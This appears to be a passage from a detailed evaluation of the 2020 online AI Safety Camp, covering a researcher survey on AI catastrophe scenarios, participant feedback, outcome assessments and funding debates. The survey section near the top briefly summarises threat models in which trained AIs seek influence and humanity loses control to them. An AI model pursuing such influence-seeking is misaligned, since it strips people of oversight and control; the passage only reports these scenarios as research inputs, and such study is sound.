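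- Part 2 of "What failure looks like", an essay by Paul Christiano: training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- Part 1 of the same essay: AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
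- War: developments in AI worsen a war between humans, and the war causes the catastrophe.
- Misuse: someone deliberately uses AI in a way that causes a catastrophe outside such a war.

A sixth option covered everything else. In every question, the team assumed that a catastrophe had happened, so the answers don show how likely one is. The answers also don't represent the views of AI researchers in general, because the team wrote to people who already worked on these risks.

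The median estimates were close together, between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five scenarios and 20 percent for "other". But individual researchers disagreed widely. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of the answers were 5 percent or lower and a quarter were 20 percent or higher. Every option was given 70 percent or more by at least one respondent. Of all respondents, 51 percent gave 5 percent or less to at least two of the options, so they were not spreading the probability evenly.

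Clarke and colleagues also calculated how far the answers were from the mean on average. The figure was 13 percentage points for "Superintelligence" and between 9 and 18 across all the options. To give a sense of scale, they imagined six equal camps, each completely certain of a different option. The mean for every option would be one sixth. One respondent in six would be five sixths away from it, and the other five would be one sixth away:

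$$\frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{5}{6} + \frac{5}{6}\cdot\frac{1}{6} = \frac{10}{36} \approx 28\%$$

The real disagreement was therefore between about a third and two thirds of what total polarisation would produce. However, respondents' median confidence in their own numbers was only 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die).

The medians can also understate the probability respondents gave to takeover by AI. The medians for the first three scenarios add up to less than 40 percent, but the median of respondents' totals for those three was 50 percent. This can happen when people favour different scenarios. If three people each put 50 percent on a different one of the three and nothing on the other two, the median for each scenario is zero, although all three people give takeover a 50 percent chance.

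Clarke and colleagues concluded that researchers should examine the less familiar scenarios more closely, because "Superintelligence" had received far more attention than the others but not a much higher estimate. They also cited the size of the "other" category, since most of the scenarios respondents described there had no public write-up. But at least a few of those were variations on the first three scenarios, so the category's size partly reflected how narrowly the team had worded its options. The team acknowledged that persistent disagreement might mean the question is hard to make progress on, but thought people had not yet tried very much.

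Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence", the classic scenario, since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warned that these respondents had not necessarily stopped believing in a rapid takeover and might only have come to expect some other catastrophe to happen first.

#### What the estimates can support

The survey counted a catastrophe as due to AI if different decisions about developing, using or governing AI would have prevented it. A reader of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* pointed out that this definition includes a nuclear war in 2050 without any advanced AI, if a safe advanced AI would have stopped it. The team had intended to include such cases but admitted that the instructions should have been clearer. Another reader objected to combining the dangers of too much AI and too little, since they call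 for opposite actions. The team replied that the survey was about what might go wrong, not what to do about it. Schuett agreed that criticism of the definition was justified, but guessed that most participants had not thought of this point and that it had probably not distorted the results much.

The scenarios also overlapped, despite the exclusions in their wording. Schuett called the results "signposts" that should be treated with caution. Respondents had been told to skip any scenario they had considered for less than an hour. A reader asked whether people who favoured one scenario tended to favour another. Clarke found only weak correlations, but added that the one-hour rule might have hidden stronger ones.

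In 2023 a reader, Maxime Riché, used the estimates to compare areas of work and calculated that improving cooperation might be half as important as the hardest part of AI alignment. Clarke advised against such calculations because the respondents were so uncertain and because areas of work do not match scenarios one to one. For example, better cooperation could make both war and a disaster with misaligned AI less likely. Riché replied that uncertainty could be a reason to spread effort across several areas. That is fair, but his ratio is still unreliable because it depends on assigning each scenario to one area.

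The public post is a shortened version. The team said it didn't publish the full results widely because of the risk of bad publicity, but it shared them with researchers at FHI and elsewhere. In the post, it offered them to anyone who wrote to explain why they wanted them, and said it might publish them later.

### Where the results appeared

Four of the six teams have traceable results, which came out separately over more than a year. Shimi's post was online by early June 2020, and Makiievskyi and colleagues put their draft on their own website that July. The survey followed in June 2021 and the preference-extraction results in August 2021. *AI Safety Camp*, a forum index of posts about the programme, includes joint accounts of the teams' work for the fifth, eighth and tenth camps but none for the fourth.

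## How organisers, participants and outsiders judged the camp

The fourth camp had 24 participants, one of whom dropped out early, and the organisers collected 19 feedback forms afterwards. The average scores seem to come from only 18 of these forms, because 19 whole-number answers cannot average 3.83. The table compares the averages with the scores for Madrid and the fifth camp. Scores are out of 5 unless marked otherwise.

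| Question | Madrid, 2019 | Fourth camp, 2020 | Fifth camp, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | 4.46 | 3.83 | 4.16 |
| Would recommend the camp | 4.58 | 8.44 of 10 | 8.21 of 10 |
| Preparation phase | 3.85 | 3.83 | – |
| Team formation | 4.27 | 3.83 | 4.22 |
| Topic generation | 3.92 | 4.11 | 4.06 |
| Socialising | 3.31 | 3.39 | – |
| Mentors and feedback | – | 3.72 | 3.58 |
| Own productivity | – | 3.33 | 3.32 |
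| Would ask a teammate for help | – | 4.33 | 4.00 |
| Would ask someone from another team | – | 3.28 | 3.00 |

Participants were less satisfied overall than those in Madrid had been. The loss of the shared house may explain part of the drop, since the preparation phase, which took place online in both years, scored almost the same. It is less likely to explain the lower score for team formation, because teams normally formed over calls before the sprint began. There were fewer people and teams than in Madrid, so participants may have had less choice. Socialising scored slightly higher than in Madrid, where people had lived together for nine days, perhaps because participants expected less of an online event.

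The last two rows show that participants were fairly likely to ask a teammate for help after the camp, but much less likely to ask someone from another team. They had spent the ten days on video calls with their own team, with no shared meals at which to meet the others. The organisers had not asked this question in Madrid, so it is unclear whether living together narrows the gap. Later online camps scored even lower on contact between teams, with 2.50 at the eighth and ninth. Those camps were much larger and spread part-time work over months, so a short camp with everyone working at once may have been better for meeting people than the formats that replaced it.

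The samples are too small for fine comparisons. If answers had a standard deviation of one point, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 between groups of 18 and 25 people. The improvement in topic generation is smaller than that, and the fall in team formation is not much larger. Overall satisfaction fell by 0.63, but the organisers had reworded the question to ask how satisfied people were with the camp instead of how they felt about it. The participants had also applied for a trip to Toronto and then spent the camp at home in the first months of a pandemic. People who joined the fifth camp knew it would be online, which could explain part of its higher score.

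### The organisers' own view

The organisers published a retrospective on the first camp but do not seem to have published one on the fourth. In their notes, they looked closely at four participants who seemed more advanced, for example because they had published with a researcher at an AI safety organisation. Such people give up more to attend, since they could be doing research elsewhere. Two of the four were very happy working with their teams, and two guessed that the camp had been worth more than what they would have done otherwise. On each question, the organisers found the views of the other two unclear.

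The notes on the Madrid camp are harsher. An experienced researcher there concluded, roughly, that it was "on the edge of fundable", and the organisers thought it was probably their worst-organised camp. Yet its participants gave higher satisfaction scores than those at the fourth camp, so a high score is weak evidence that a camp was well run.

Remmelt Ellen doubted that the fourth camp had made much difference to Adam Shimi's output. Shimi was already working on goal-directedness before applying and, in Ellen's opinion, would probably have written about as many posts without the camp. The camp may have done more for the posts' content, which Ellen's judgement does not cover. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, fund manager Adam Gleave praised the literature review that Shimi later wrote with two teammates as an excellent introduction to the area.

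One of those teammates, Joe Collman, was not new to the field either. Habryka reported that in November 2019, in the same round as the Toronto grant, the fund gave Collman $10,000 to learn about AI safety and study debate between AI systems as a safety method. So at least two of the team's four members did not enter the field through the camp.

The organisers do not appear to have explained why they spread the fifth camp over four months. Ellen and Nix Goldowsky-Dill stayed on to run it, and Max Chiswick, from the fourth camp's reward-learning team, joined them. Participants were more satisfied than at the fourth camp, but rated their productivity almost the same. The sixth, eighth and ninth camps scored only slightly higher on productivity, at about 3.5. The middling figure for 2020 looks typical of AISC's online camps, so the rushed change of plan may not have caused it.

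### The goals set in 2018

Before the first camp, the founders defined success as having, within six months, at least three draft papers that the research community considered promising and, within a year, at least three participants who had obtained funding or a research role in AI safety or strategy. They set these goals for a camp with five teams, so a camp with six teams should have had a fair chance of meeting them.

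The fourth camp seems to have missed the goal for papers. Six months after it ended, one team had published the post on focus, with its disputed definition, and another had published the unfinished reward-learning draft. Results from two teams followed in 2021. All of these were blog posts, whereas each of the first three camps and the fifth led to at least one paper. Teams may have had promising drafts that they never made public, and six months is a short deadline. A paper that one team began in Gran Canaria in 2018 appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, only in 2021.

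The camp probably met its goal for careers, or came close. In April 2021, eleven months after the camp, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent research. In the same round it gave David Manheim $80,000 for a group project on how the risks from AI fit together, and his application named Alexis Carlier, from the survey team, among the researchers the project would support. If the summer fellowship that supported the survey went to someone other than Carlier, three participants found support for research.

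However, this goal counts anyone who finds a position, whether or not the camp helped. The organisers of the first camp reported that they had met it less than a month after the camp ended, and some of those participants were probably close to a grant or a job before they arrived. It is also unclear whether the camp helped Shimi get the grant. Shimi had a doctorate in computer science, a longstanding interest in the topic, and about an hour a week of informal mentoring from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Gleave listed the doctorate and the mentoring among the reasons for the grant and did not mention the camp.

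### Mentoring and remote work

The Long-Term Future Fund looked at the programme more closely in the same 2021 round, before giving it $85,000 for one virtual and one physical camp. Oliver Habryka surveyed some past participants and talked to alumni who had since done promising work. Some reported very substantial benefits, and none had noticed any substantial harm. At worst, they thought the camp was only slightly less valuable than what they would have done instead. Habryka also saw more demand for such events than before, and few alternatives. But he still worried about mentoring, which as far as he could tell had not improved much since he first raised the problem in 2019.

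This inquiry partly provided the closer look that Habryka had promised in August 2019, though he did not separate the fourth camp from the others. Asking people about their alternatives is also a better test than asking whether they enjoyed themselves. Still, alumni who have done promising work are more likely than most to remember a camp favourably.

Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher, interviewed a sample of participants and mentors in early 2022 and wrote about the camp in *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022). He had expected its main value to be signalling, by which participants could show employers and collaborators what they could do. After the interviews, he attributed 35 percent of the value to people testing whether the work suited them, 30 percent to signalling and 15 percent to the research itself. Participants told him that the camp was short and that they had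 not been as ambitious as possible. They wanted to make something they were proud of, and often learned more about themselves than about AI. Some decided that alignment research was not for them, which Steiner counted as a success.

By this standard, a failed experiment can still be a useful camp project. The preference-extraction team, for example, got a discouraging result but gained experience in testing an idea and deciding to drop it. The standard also makes the camp hard to fault, because both staying in the field and leaving it count as successes. It would help to know how many people made a better decision than they would have alone, but Steiner's interviews were not designed to measure that.

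Steiner found mentoring surprisingly unimportant to participants. Most mentors put in little time, so the teams made the decisions and the mentor served mainly as an occasional adviser and proofreader. According to Ellen's reply to *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, organisers of the camps before the sixth had found a suitable mentor for at most a few teams. Mostly they gave teams a list of willing people to contact after choosing a topic. From the sixth camp on, mentors proposed the projects, a change that Ellen said was meant to serve them better. The score for mentors and feedback then rose to 4.11, from 3.72 at the fourth camp and 3.58 at the fifth. Steiner's interviewees may therefore have placed a low value on mentors mainly because they got little mentoring, rather than because good mentoring isn't useful.

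His interviewees also tended to think they would prefer a remote camp, but had not tried both kinds. Steiner considered this a strong argument for working remotely, given the lower cost, although he acknowledged that it might apply mainly to machine learning. Ellen thought that conceptual research might go better at a retreat, with spontaneous conversations and flip charts. Steiner worried that a short, fixed schedule favours projects that resemble engineering over conceptual ones, because progress on engineering-like projects is easier to predict.

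The fourth camp does not fit that pattern well. Its goal-directedness team posted a definition online within a month, while the reward-learning team struggled with unfamiliar code and long training runs. But the early definition may not have been right, and the goal-directedness team went on to spend more than a year on the subject.

Ellen agreed with Steiner's estimates for the first five camps, but added that contacts made there had mattered a lot for some careers. He also defended the research, saying that he and other past organisers believed people learn to contribute by seriously attempting rigorous work together, even if what they produce in ten days has little value in itself.

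### An estimate of new researchers

In 2024 Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, published the most detailed assessment of the programme so far. They assumed that its main contribution was to bring new people into AI safety research, and tried to count those who would not have come otherwise. They surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies, about a tenth of the total. Because people with strong opinions are more likely to answer a survey, they also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. The count went as follows:

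1. They looked for people who had no publications in the field before the camp and at least one afterwards. Camp projects and work that followed from them did not count. They found 21, or 20.8 percent.
2. They removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left 8, or 7.9 percent, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.
3. They compared this with the survey, in which 4 of the 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. That is 16.7 percent of those who replied, but only 1.6 percent of all 249 participants if it was pivotal for nobody else.

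From this they estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants become researchers because of the camp, and gave the range a 70 percent chance of being right. Applied to the 24 people at the fourth camp, it would mean one or two new researchers. This is only an illustration, as Holton and Yagudin do not say which camps the eight people attended. With numbers this small, the result could easily be zero. If each participant independently had a 7.9 percent chance, the probability that none of the 24 would become a researcher is

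$$(1 - 0.079)^{24} \approx 0.14$$

or about one in seven.

Holton and Yagudin estimated what future camps would cost per new researcher, using the organisers' proposed budgets of 60,000 to 300,000 dollars a year and assuming 100 participants. The smaller budget with a 5 percent success rate gives 12,000 dollars per new researcher, and the larger with 10 percent gives 30,000. Swapping the success rates gives 6,000 and 60,000. They compared these costs with the 53,000 dollars a year that the Long-Term Future Fund typically paid people to build up their skills, and concluded that the camp was good value. The fourth camp spent far less than either budget, so these figures do not show its own cost per new researcher.

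The count has some problems. Arb tracked 101 people from the three camps, but the organisers' records show only 91 participants. The assessment also lists 32 participants for the fourth camp, which was the number accepted. The sample therefore probably includes some people who never attended. Leaving them out would raise the rate only slightly, to 8.8 percent if all eight researchers did attend. A larger problem is that the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety, so someone with no publications may already have been on the way into the field. Holton and Yagudin acknowledge this, but a publication record cannot show what participants would have done without the camp.

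They also disclosed a conflict of interest. AISC's organisers commissioned the assessment from Arb for $10,000. Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are both alumni of the camp, and the assessment presents Leech as typical of the researchers the camp produced. Sam Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment on the text before publication.

One reader of the assessment also objected that the camps had differed too much in format and leadership to be evaluated together. Holton replied that this was why the tracking covered only camps 4 to 6, which were online and had a more consistent format. The claim about format is only partly true, because the fourth camp was a ten-day sprint and the sixth lasted almost five months.

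An organiser of MATS, a programme that pairs junior researchers with established mentors, argued that training programmes often help people enter the field sooner, even if they would have entered it anyway. The count leaves out this benefit, which may be the one that best fits someone like Shimi. An alumnus valued the camp mainly for the social encouragement to attempt research at all, and guessed that this works twenty times better in person. If so, the fourth camp lost more by moving online than its participants' ratings of socialising suggest.

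### The funding debate of 2024

In January 2024 the organisers announced that the ninth camp might be the last, because they had no money for another. In the discussion that followed, one critic suspected that funders had good reasons for turning them down. The critic said that AISC was unlikely to attract the best people because MATS had become more prestigious, and that nearly all the papers the organisers listed dated from 2021 or earlier. The critic also objected to counting researchers, since a few people produce most of the valuable work, and pointed out that the Arb assessment was not independent.

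Linda Linsefors replied that AISC was not trying to be MATS, which selects a few people for a few well-known mentors. She said AISC gives many more people a chance, including those with jobs who can only take part online and part-time, and some of them go on to MATS later. She also said the list of papers covered only work done directly at the camps, and that most of the value lay in what alumni did afterwards. She agreed that exceptional researchers matter most and had asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni. Linsefors said that she and Ellen had asked for an honest evaluation. Ellen called the conflict of interest a valid concern and advised readers to treat the report with some caution.

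Another objection was to Ellen's writing, which argues that advanced AI can never be controlled well enough to be safe. Linsefors, who thought safe AI was probably possible, replied that each organiser chose projects separately and that most projects were in her part of the programme. In any case, the projects at the fourth camp came from its participants.

Habryka said he recommended against funding a later camp because he was unexcited by almost all of the proposed projects and their leaders. He expected camps after 2021 to be substantially worse than earlier ones, but felt "pretty good" about the fund's past grants, including the one for Toronto.

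The organisers also had few other places to apply. They explained in *Funding case AI Safety Camp* that they did not fit the grant programmes of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, because they had no university affiliation and did not select heavily for people they considered highly promising. The appeal raised just enough to pay Linsefors and Ellen for one more camp, according to *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. In their next appeal, *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*, they reported that projects begun at the camps had received 1.4 million dollars in grants. These grants show that other funders saw promise in some of the work, but not how much of it would have happened without the camp.
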